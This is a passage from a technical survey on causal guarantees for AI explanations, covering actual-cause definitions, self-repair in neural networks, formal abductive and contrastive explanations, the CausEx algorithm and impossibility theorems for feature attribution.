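- C1 (dependence): changing X to x′, together with some of those other variables, removes the outcome, and no smaller part of the combined change could do so.
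- C2 (production): there is a path from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause.
- C3 (asymmetry): if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met C1 and C2 in its turn.

Moving the switch changes both paths, so we may not adjust either of them. The lamp therefore stays on, and C1 fails. One fire does not affect the other, so we may suppose that the other did not occur, and each fire is a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause because we may suppose that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives without either throw, and "Suzy hits", the intermediate variable on her path, is also a cause. Billy's throw fails C2 because "Billy hits" was false and would still be false if he had not thrown.

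The definition covers only causes that consist of a single variable. Under it, the rejected applicant's low savings are a cause by themselves, because it allows us to suppose that the postcode was favoured. The explanation "low savings caused the rejection" therefore gives a cause under this definition, but only part of one under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

### Which variables the model includes

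Suppose we leave out the two variables that record whose rock hit. The equations for the bottle then simplify to

bottle shatters = Suzy throws OR Billy throws,

which has the same form as the equation for the fires. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition both throws are now causes, including Billy's. If we also take Billy's throw as given instead of treating it as a variable, we get

bottle shatters = Suzy throws OR NOT Suzy throws,

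which is always true, as with the lamp. Suzy's throw is then not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim point out that any definition that excludes switches must also exclude Suzy in this last model, because nothing in the equations distinguishes her from a switch.

Intermediate variables or a more detailed outcome can supply the missing information. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, Alice and Bob each ask a server to store a file. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice's request caused the stored result. If it keeps the last, only Bob's did, and if it merges the files, both did. If the outcome records only whether the server stored anything, both requests are causes in all three cases.

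Halpern's definition also depends on the choice of variables. In one of his examples, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track rather than the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. Her action is not a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track it took, but it is a cause if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right". Halpern would rule out the second verdict by ranking situations by how normal they are, since it is abnormal for a train to avoid the left-hand track when the switch points left. Lee and Bareinboim's objection to his definition therefore depends partly on the fact that they give each path its own variable.

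If a guarantee did not specify its variable set, a developer could change which explanations are true by redrawing the diagram of the system.

### Causes as parts of a sufficient explanation

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, developed an account specifically for explanations of AI. A *sufficient explanation* lists values that guarantee an outcome and the intermediate variables that nobody may interfere with if the guarantee is to hold. A good one contains nothing superfluous. An actual value is a cause, *rather than* some alternative value, if it belongs to a good sufficient explanation and the alternative could not have taken its place.

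In one example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000. Her income guarantees approval by itself, but it fails the but-for test because her savings alone would also have been enough. On Beckers's account, earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is a cause of the approval, since 200,000 would not have guaranteed it. Knowing this helps her if she wants to spend her savings and is considering a job that pays less.

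The condition about alternatives rules out some causes that seem wrong. If a fire sets off sprinklers that put it out, the fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But the building would also have been guaranteed to survive without a fire, whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire did not cause it to survive.

Beckers counts some switches as causes. Suppose one reviewer rejects every religious job applicant and another rejects everyone who is not religious, so nobody gets the job. The equations are the same as for the switch, with rejection in place of the light. Beckers holds that a religious applicant's religion caused her rejection and that the process is unfair to her. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, her religion was not a cause.

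Beckers's verdict seems more plausible here, so the "correct" answer for switches may be less settled than it appears in the comparison table. It may depend on whether people care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. An auditor could not discover this problem by changing the entry for religion and rerunning the process, because the result would always be a rejection.

Beckers also proves that several of the notions he distinguishes coincide when no input affects another. A bank's form meets this condition if its entries are the only variables. The disputes about the rock and switch examples then largely disappear, because there are no intermediate variables to hold fixed. People can still disagree about whether low savings is a cause or only part of one.

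### Backup components in neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that research on the internals of neural networks has inherited the weaknesses of the but-for test. Researchers usually remove or patch one component and check whether the output changes. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum on their own, removing just one hardly changes anything, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

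Preemption occurs when one component produces an effect and another would produce it if the first were missing. Mueller expects that removing components one at a time will find the main component but not the backup. This assumes that the backup is imperfect, since with a perfect backup, removing either component alone would not change the output. Testing every combination of components is not feasible, so as a partial remedy Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones.

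The definitions disagree about an idealised backup that is active exactly when the main component is not. The output is "main OR backup", where backup = NOT main, which are the same equations as the switch. The main component is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because we may hold the backup inactive. It is not a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition unless the model also has a variable for the signal that feeds the backup. We could then suppose that signal absent, as we did with Billy's throw. Whether a list of causes is complete without the main component would therefore depend on the definition and on whether the model includes that variable.

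Mueller also warns that even when each step in a chain is verified to cause the next, the first step may not cause the output. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes her to duck, and ducking causes her to survive, but the boulder does not cause her to survive. But keeping only the components that affect the output can hide how a network builds up its intermediate results. An earlier study of the small language model Pythia-70M found an internal feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activity as the outcome and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

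Only experiments can show how often real networks have backups. The first known case came from GPT-2 small completing the sentence about John and Mary. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined three attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the correct name to the output. When researchers remove them, some later heads contribute more to the right answer, an effect known as *self-repair*. This happens partly because a later head normally suppresses the word the model is about to predict, and it has less to suppress once the copying stops. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a whole attention layer makes another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

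Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the model's score for the correct next word with the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score:

self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who kept only components whose removal lowers the score by more than 0.25 would discard this head.

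Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually partial and varied a lot from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales the combined output of all components. Removing a head tends to shrink that total, so normalisation scales up what remains. This makes the head look less important than it was, even if no other component takes over.

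They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). The contribution of a later part r to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

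E(r) = own(r) + γ(r)λ.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they counteract the core neurons in proportion to the signal, even before anything is removed. A backup that switches on only when the signal fails would produce a bend in the line, but straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

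If this is right, much of what looks like preemption is the loss of opposition that was already present in the intact model. Removing an opposing part alone would usually reveal the opposition, but not always. For example, if own(r) is 0.5 and γ(r) is −0.5, the part contributes nothing in the intact model, so removing it alone has no effect. When the core signal is neutral, the same part contributes 0.5.

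The evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights pointed towards words for truth or falsity. The linear relationship fails once the signal goes far beyond λ = −1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the causes of self-repair may differ between tasks. Their account also does not explain why self-repair varies so much from word to word in ordinary text.

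Neither result shows that large language models contain true overdetermination. Mueller knew of no confirmed case in 2024, and noted that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can be found. But even partial self-repair makes removing one component at a time an unreliable way to show that an explanation is complete.

### The model or the world

People who agree on a definition of a cause can still disagree about which system to apply it to. Baron looks only at the AI model to find what caused its output. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that the target should be the causal model of the process that generated the data.

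Karimi divides requests for explanation into six questions, two each about the data, the model's workings and particular decisions. He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six accurately and completely, and that using any other causal model, whether it differs in an equation or in the distribution of background factors, leads to at least one wrong answer.

The second theorem is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model and assumes that any two candidate models differ on at least one of the six questions, so the result follows almost immediately. The question that a wrong model gets wrong may also be about the data, which may not matter to someone who wants to know why a bank's software rejected them. Karimi describes the theorems as an ideal for methods to approximate, much as statisticians compare a classifier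 with the best one theoretically possible.

The case for looking beyond the model to the world is stronger when people want to act on an explanation. In an example from Beckers, a bank rejects an applicant who earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000. If his savings stay fixed, he needs to earn a little over 100,000. But if his savings are 30% of his income plus an initial deposit of 2,500, a higher income would also have raised his savings, and a little over 85,000 would have been enough. An explanation based on the model alone would then overstate the raise he needs by about 15,000. Questions such as why most successful applicants are men also require knowledge of the world.

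Whether a feature causes a decision also depends on whether the model makes the decision or only predicts it. In Beckers's example, everyone with savings of more than a million rents a safety deposit box, and a model trained on past loan decisions might learn to approve anyone who has one. Renting a box causes approval if the bank lets the model decide, but has no effect if loan officers still decide by income and savings.

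The main argument for considering only the AI model is that we can know it completely. Mueller notes that researchers have full access to a network's components and connections and can intervene on any of them. The world's causal model is much harder to establish. Karimi acknowledges that hidden common causes can mislead an analysis, and that even unlimited observational data are often consistent with several causal models. He accepts most of what Baron's argument requires, since he also distinguishes the AI model's own causal structure from the world's and calls research on network internals a successful case of exact causal discovery.

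*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) defines versions of both guarantees for causal models of the world. An attribution is *causally admissible* if it gives a score of zero to every variable that could not have affected the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations. It has *explanatory power* if it gives a variable a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would. The paper proves that its own method, a causal version of Shapley values, is admissible and has explanatory power for almost all causal models.

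Admissibility is a weaker requirement than Baron's basic guarantee because it lets the other variables take any values, as Woodward's wording does. An admissible method may therefore give a non-zero score to an applicant's low savings even though the bank approved her because of her high income. The exact scores also depend on facts about the world that data may not determine. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues could give only upper and lower bounds.

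The two guarantees, as Baron stated them, concern what produced the model's output, so the model seems the right system to examine. Advice also depends on facts about the world outside the model, and is only as certain as our knowledge of them. The bank in Beckers's example can verify that raising the income entry to just over 100,000 reverses the decision, but it can promise approval at an income of just over 85,000 only if it knows how the applicant's savings would change with income.

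## Proving and listing every cause among a model's inputs

If a model is small enough, a proof can provide both of Baron's guarantees. Researchers in formal explainability write the model as a set of logical constraints and use an automated solver to check whether any input contradicts a proposed explanation. They usually treat the inputs as the only variables, so most disputes about the rock and switch examples do not arise.

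### Sets that fix a decision and sets that reverse it

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, define two kinds of explanation. Let κ be the model, v the actual input and c the actual decision, so that κ(v) = c. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set X of features whose actual values fix the decision whatever the other features are:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

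A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set Y of features whose values one can change so as to change the decision while the other features keep theirs:

for some input x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

For the rejected loan applicant, the contrastive explanations are the two minimal changes, {income} and {savings, postcode}.

Every abductive explanation must include income, because the bank would approve the applicant if her income rose. It must also include savings or postcode, because the bank would approve her even on her current income if both became favourable. Keeping her income and either of the other two unchanged guarantees rejection, so the abductive explanations are {income, savings} and {income, postcode}.

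The two families determine each other. A *hitting set* of a family shares at least one member with every set in it. To hit both {income} and {savings, postcode}, a set needs income and either savings or postcode, so the minimal hitting sets are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, income alone hits both abductive explanations, and so do savings and postcode together.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) built on Raymond Reiter's 1980s theory of fault diagnosis to prove that, for every model and input, fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If the set misses a contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and they can reverse the decision. If the set includes a feature from every contrastive explanation,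 any reversal would require changing a fixed feature.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that when no input affects another, contrastive explanations are also the actual causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The definition allows us to hold other variables at their actual values, but this makes no difference here because independent inputs keep those values anyway.

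This definition is stricter than the test for nearest counterfactuals. Mr Jones's nearest counterfactual combined a slightly higher income with an MBA, but a larger rise in income alone would have been enough, so the set {income, MBA} is not minimal. If the MBA belongs to no other minimal set, it is not a cause, even though it can affect the model's output. A method that reports nearest counterfactuals can therefore fail the basic guarantee under this definition. This cannot happen on forms with only yes-or-no entries, where any smaller set of changes that worked would also be nearer.

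Unlike some popular methods, abductive explanations cannot give the same reasons for opposite decisions, because values that guarantee one decision cannot all appear in an input that receives the other. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the fault with a story about a bank that approves one friend's application and declines another's, but gives both the same reasons, an age range and an income range. They report that similar situations arose up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models.

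### Deciding about every feature

A cause is easy to miss, even in a small model. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. The tree predicts "skip" for anything long and "read" for anything short, unless it is a follow-up by an unknown author. For a short, new book by a known author, they give {length, newness} as the only abductive explanation. But {length, author} is another, because the tree predicts "read" for any short book by a known author, whether it is new or a follow-up. The tree never checks the author of a new book, so the author is not on the branch that leads to this prediction.

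*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. For the rejected applicant, income is necessary, savings and postcode are relevant but not necessary, and marital status is irrelevant. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision, so necessary features are what Baron calls causes on their own. The other relevant features are only parts of causes.

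*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so either kind can define relevance. Certifying that a list of relevant features is complete requires deciding, for every feature, whether it belongs to any such explanation. This is the *feature relevancy problem*. Finding one explanation that contains a feature is enough to prove it relevant, but proving it irrelevant requires ruling out every explanation that could contain it.

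Baron's list also shows how the features group into causes, but there may be too many groups to print. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least 10 favourable entries out of 20, and an applicant has all 20. Changing any 11 entries is a minimal change that reverses the approval, so the list would contain 167,960 groups. A list of relevant features would have only 20 items.

Finding one abductive explanation is comparatively simple. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a procedure that starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and tries to free them one at a time. After each step, a solver looks for an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different decision. If there is none, the feature stays free. For the rejected applicant:

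- Freeing income allows an approval, so income stays fixed.
- Freeing savings does not, because the postcode is still unfavoured, so savings stays free.
- Freeing postcode as well would now allow an approval, so postcode stays fixed.
- Freeing marital status makes no difference, so it stays free.

The result is {income, postcode}. If postcode had come before savings, the result would have been {income, savings}. One pass is always enough, because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee.

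To decide whether a particular feature is relevant, Huang and colleagues look for a set that guarantees the decision with the feature but not without it. Any abductive explanation inside such a set must contain the feature. Their algorithm guesses a set, tests it and uses each failure to exclude further guesses. Here is how it could establish that marital status is irrelevant to the rejection:

| Guess | Result of the test | What later guesses must satisfy |
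|---|---|---|
| marital status | does not guarantee rejection | include income, savings or postcode |
| marital status, income | does not guarantee rejection | include savings or postcode |
| marital status, income, savings | guarantees rejection even without marital status | not include both income and savings |
| marital status, income, postcode | guarantees rejection even without marital status | not include both income and postcode |
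| marital status, savings, postcode | does not guarantee rejection | include income |

No set satisfies all five conditions, so marital status is not part of any abductive explanation. The algorithm establishes this by testing five of the eight sets that contain marital status. The set {savings, income} is enough to prove that savings is relevant, because it guarantees the rejection and income alone does not.

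### How the difficulty depends on the model

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one can compute all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The method takes each end point with the opposite decision and lists the features on its branch whose required values differ from the actual ones. The minimal sets among these lists are the contrastive explanations. The book tree has two end points labelled "skip", which give {length} and {newness, author}, so this method finds the author straight away.

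Checking a single set is also easy for a *monotonic* model, such as the bank's formula, in which improving an entry never makes the decision worse. One runs the model twice, first with all the free features at their worst values and then with all of them at their best. The fixed values guarantee a decision if both runs produce it. But Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic models. All known algorithms for NP-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case.

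The problem is probably harder still for random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) and for neural networks. *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for several families of models. Even checking a proposed solution is hard, unlike for a typical NP problem such as a large sudoku, because one must show that the proposed set of features fixes the decision for *every* combination of values of the other features.

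These results concern the worst case. In experiments on random forests trained on public datasets, the guess-and-exclude algorithm from Huang and colleagues was orders of magnitude faster than general solvers for such problems. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that computing a single abductive explanation for a large random forest is often faster than running Anchors, a popular method that offers no guarantee. Kelly and Chockler therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that one can compute these explanations effectively only for monotonic or linear models.

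Neural networks have been the main exception. Each unit in a typical network outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. A solver has to allow for both cases at every unit, so a network with 480 units has up to 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining them, but in 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev described efficient solutions for neural networks as still elusive.

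Four years later, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reported that the necessary proofs still did not scale to state-of-the-art models. Its method works for networks that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. It needs far fewer proofs, each about only one of the small networks. Such methods rely on a *verifier*, a program that proves a property of a network for every input in a region or finds a counterexample. If the verifier runs out of time, the procedure above can keep the feature fixed. The resulting set still guarantees the decision but may not be minimal. A timeout is more serious for a complete list because it leaves open whether the feature is a cause.

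The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) lists every cause for networks with up to 8,160 hidden units, but with only ten yes-or-no inputs. Ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations, few enough to run the network on all of them. An image classifier with 50,000 pixels has far too many combinations for this.

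### Pixels as causes

Kelly and Chockler define causes for image classifiers by building on work that Chockler published with Halpern and others in 2024. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed value, such as black, replaces it. A final variable records whether the classifier still gives the image its original label. No pixel affects another. They then define three kinds of pixel set:

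- A *sufficient* set is a minimal set that produces the original label when every other pixel is masked.
- A *necessary* set is a minimal set whose masking changes the label.
- A *complete* set is a minimal set that has both properties.

The necessary sets are the actual causes of the original label in this model, since masking pixels is the only change the model allows. (The paper also equates contrastive explanations with sufficient sets. That seems right only if one starts from the fully masked image and asks what prevents it from getting the label. For the rejected applicant, with favourable entries as the masks, {income} is necessary but not sufficient.)

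"Complete" has yet another meaning here. With the same masks, {income, savings} is a complete set because it preserves the rejection when everything else is favourable, and masking it leads to approval. But it leaves out the postcode, so a set can be complete in this sense without providing complete certification.

Revealing more of an image can change a label that a few pixels already produce. In one example, the classifier ResNet50 labels a whole picture "ladybug" and gives the same label when only a small part is visible. When Kelly and Chockler revealed a few more pixels (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. A sufficient set may therefore work for only one particular masking.

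To deal with this, they also define sets of pixels that must produce the label in many contexts rather than one. If the contexts cover all possible values of the other pixels, these sets are equivalent to abductive explanations. If the contexts are only versions of one image with parts blacked out, the guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover cases where other objects fill those parts.

Computing any of these sets exactly is intractable, so the algorithms approximate them. The main algorithm ranks pixels by an estimate of how much each contributes to the label. It then moves down the ranking, adding each pixel to a masked image and removing it from the original. It stops when the model gives the masked image the original label with enough confidence and gives the other image a different label.

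Before it stops, the algorithm runs the classifier on both of these images, confirming that the returned pixels produce the label against the chosen mask and that masking them changes the label. The pixels therefore include at least one actual cause. However, the algorithm does not check whether a smaller set would do, so some of the pixels may be superfluous, and it does not check other maskings or look for other causes. Its output thus has neither of Baron's guarantees, although the definitions would support both.

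The results also depend on the ranking. With rankings from Kelly and Chockler's tool, ReX, sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of an image. With rankings from LIME, another popular explanation method, they took up about 14%. With rankings from a third method, Grad-CAM, they contained about 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but more than 30,000 on a different classifier. Minimal sets can differ in size, but many of the larger ones probably contained pixels that made no difference.

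A label can also stay the same while the classifier's confidence changes greatly. ResNet50 recognised a wash basin in one picture with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set produced the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. The complete set reached about 0.76, more than the whole image, and 82% of the image had to be visible to bring the confidence back to 0.6. The causes of the label may therefore differ from the causes of the classifier's confidence in it, so it needs to be clear which one a guarantee covers.

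### When inputs depend on one another

The methods so far assume that any combination of inputs is possible. Suppose that nobody with a low income has high savings. A low income would then guarantee rejection, so adding savings or postcode to the explanation would be redundant. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

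Strobel and colleagues handle dependence among the inputs by adding a structural causal model of them. Its variables are all binary, and a neural network maps the inputs to a number. Their algorithm, CausEx, returns all minimal actual causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

Their main example, separate from the loan form used above, is a network that scores an applicant's risk of default from five features. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure (roughly, debt without security) and no guarantor. The network scores her at 0.66, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or above as high risk. In the causal model, income affects expenses, both affect cash flow, and cash flow and the guarantor affect unsecured exposure.

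Testing a possible cause means switching its variables to their opposite values, while every other variable either follows its equation or stays at its actual value. Each variable therefore has three possible roles, so n variables allow up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables.

CausEx groups these combinations into *regions*. Within a region, some variables are undecided, meaning they may either follow their equations or keep their actual values. The algorithm gives each variable a range that covers every value it could take in the region. It passes these ranges through the equations and then through the network, layer by layer. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b is 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2a − b) must output something between 0 and 1. The last range is a *bound* on the risk score.

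If the whole range is at or above 0.5, nothing in the region makes the applicant low risk, so the algorithm discards the region. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause, provided no smaller part of it is one. Otherwise the algorithm *splits* the region by picking an undecided variable, which follows its equation in one half and keeps its actual value in the other. It then calculates new bounds for both halves. The bounds may be wider than necessary, but this only causes extra splits, not wrong answers.

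For high income, the first bound runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether high income is a cause. After splits on cash flow and expenses, all four regions are high risk, so it is not a cause. Negative cash flow needs one split. If unsecured exposure follows its equation, improving this applicant's cash flow would lead her to acquire unsecured exposure, and her risk would stay high. If the exposure is held at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a cause. High expenses are the other cause, since changing them gives a score of 0.41.

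CausEx tests single variables first, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. Strobel and colleagues prove that it always finishes and returns exactly the set of actual causes. This meets both of Baron's guarantees for a particular network, input, causal model and definition of the outcome. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. The software uses high-precision arithmetic to recheck the causes it finds and treats scores very close to the threshold as undecided, but these steps do not rule out every rounding error. CausEx and an exhaustive search returned the same causes in every case that both completed.

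### How far the algorithm scales

The main tests used randomly generated causal models and a network with 480 hidden units, and limited each run to 180 seconds. CausEx finished every run with up to 28 variables. A third of its runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. The exhaustive search no longer finished within the limit at 22 variables.

That search could have been more efficient. In any complete assignment of values to the variables, the ones that must have been changed are those that match neither their actual values nor the values their equations give. An exhaustive search of 28 variables therefore needs to check only 2²⁸ assignments, about 268 million, rather than 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of roles. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of using bounds at this size, although an exhaustive search would be infeasible with twice as many variables.

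CausEx can handle more variables if it searches only for small causes. With a maximum of eight variables per cause, it finished almost every run with up to 38 variables, but only one of the nine runs with 56. The restricted search is complete only for causes within the limit. It could miss a large share of the total, because only 59.4% of the causes found in the unrestricted runs had eight variables or fewer.

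Of the 115 unrestricted runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, and 29.6% had at least 15. A method that reports only one cause would have given an incomplete explanation in more than two-thirds of these runs. Another 18.3% had no cause, because no allowed change moved the network's output far enough to count as a different outcome. The models were artificial, so the proportions may be quite different for real decisions.

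### Food assistance and the assumed causal model

Strobel and colleagues also applied CausEx to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main US food-assistance programme. They trained a network to predict whether a review of a household's case would find an error, which could help officials choose cases to review. Ten of its 20 yes-or-no inputs record basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether the household has an elderly or disabled member, follow from these under federal regulations. The network flagged households with 11 distinct profiles in the test data, and CausEx listed all the causes for each profile, typically in under five seconds.

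The median profile had 23 causes. When the researchers treated all 20 inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They then checked all 1,118 causes from the independent version against the regulations. Of these, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, because the change no longer reversed the prediction once the derived inputs had adjusted. Only 166 matched a cause from the original version. The remaining 785 reversed the prediction but included more changes than necessary.

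The spurious causes depended on contradictory records, such as a household with an elderly member but no "elderly or disabled" member. They hold for the network alone, which would respond to such a record if someone entered it, but not for the whole system, in which software calculates the second entry from the first. The 14.9% figure applies only to this network and these rules. In the artificial tests, 5.0% of the causes found by assuming independence were spurious. The results were also incomplete, with only a third of the true minimal causes recovered.

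To prove that CausEx is correct, Strobel and colleagues assume that the causal model of the inputs faithfully represents the dependencies in the real world, whether experts write the model or an algorithm learns it from data. This assumption is unusually easy to defend in the food-assistance study, because the researchers used the regulations to calculate the derived inputs.

Even so, the causal model is not entirely faithful. Two of the ten basic facts are whether a household's assets are at most $2,750 and whether they are at most $4,250. The first implies the second, but the causal model treats them as independent. CausEx can therefore consider a household whose assets are both at most $2,750 and more than $4,250. Some of the causes it reports may depend on impossible households, as the spurious ones did.

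An incorrect dependency can also remove a cause from the list. Suppose the bank's causal model of the rejected applicant assumes that people with high savings move to favoured postcodes. In this model, raising her savings also changes her postcode, and the bank approves her. The minimal causes become {income} and {savings}. Postcode is no longer part of any cause, because {savings, postcode} is not minimal and a better postcode alone does not reverse the rejection. The bank could then give her a provably complete list that omits her postcode, even though its formula for approving applicants has not changed.

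It therefore seems best to look for the causes of the model's output using only the dependencies that the software enforces, such as a calculated debt-to-income ratio. Anyone can check these by reading the code. A mistake about how people's savings affect where they live would then make the bank's advice worse, but it would not hide a reason for the decision.

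## Theorems on what no explanation method can guarantee

CausEx meets both of Baron's guarantees for small networks, so no theorem can show that meeting both is impossible for every method and model. The known impossibility theorems cover only particular kinds of explanation, such as scores and rankings, or methods with limited access to the model. Their relevance to causal guarantees depends on their assumptions and definitions of failure.

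### Scores that have to add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider attributions with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up as Sundararajan and colleagues required, with an average over a set of baseline inputs in place of a single baseline:

Φ₁ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

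Suppose a bank's model uses only savings, measured in thousands and spread evenly between 0 and 100 among its customers. An applicant has savings of 50. If the model returns savings/100, its output for her and its average output are both 0.5, so savings must get a score of zero. The same is true of a model that returns 1 − savings/100, and of one that always returns 0.5. A score of zero is therefore compatible with extra savings helping her, hurting her or making no difference.

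This applicant's savings are exactly average, but we can construct similar cases for almost any input. For any behaviour g of feature j near its actual value, and any score φ, we can build a model that ignores every other feature and follows g in that range. By linearity and completeness, j's score must equal g(xⱼ) minus the model's average output. We can then raise or lower the model's output outside that range until the average equals g(xⱼ) − φ, which makes the score φ.

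The construction requires some baseline inputs to fall outside the range, since otherwise the bending would not affect the average. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that bend this way. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement because the functions need only a few straight pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose someone who sees only the scores has to distinguish models whose output rises with savings from models whose output falls. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising one kind of model and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising the other. Then

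specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which people can also achieve by guessing without looking at the scores.

If we read the scores as a list of causes, they fail the complete guarantee, because savings can get a score of zero even when the model uses nothing else. The theorem is less of a problem for the basic guarantee. Suppose a model returns 0.5 for savings between 40 and 60, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.1, so the applicant's savings get a score of 0.4, even though no small change to them affects the output. The score would mislead someone who wants to know the effect of saving slightly more. But Baron's test allows large changes, and reducing her savings to 30 does change the output, so savings is a cause by his definition.

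The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether each method's scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. On simple tabular data, local methods such as the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) could do better, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

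### Scores for features that made no difference

Results about Shapley values are a bigger problem for the basic guarantee. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study models with yes-or-no inputs. They calculate Shapley values by treating each input not yet fixed as equally likely to be yes or no, rather than by comparing the actual input with a single reference input.

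One of their functions could describe a firm that sends a reminder to any customer who has agreed to be contacted and is missing exactly one of three documents. A customer who has agreed to be contacted and has supplied all three documents gets no reminder. Withdrawing any one document would trigger a reminder, so each of these withdrawals is a minimal change. No minimal change includes withdrawing her consent, because that can only prevent reminders. In formal explainability, her consent is therefore called irrelevant to this outcome.

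The Shapley value of her consent is its average effect on the chance of a reminder when we learn her four entries in random order. Consent is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the documents:

| Documents already known to be supplied | Chance of a reminder if consent is unknown | Chance once we know she consented | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
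| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is 11/64, or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to the actual output minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. This leaves −23/64 for the three documents, or −23/192 each, about −0.12. Calculating one document's score directly gives the same answer: 1/64 + 1/96 − 1/48 − 1/8 = −23/192.

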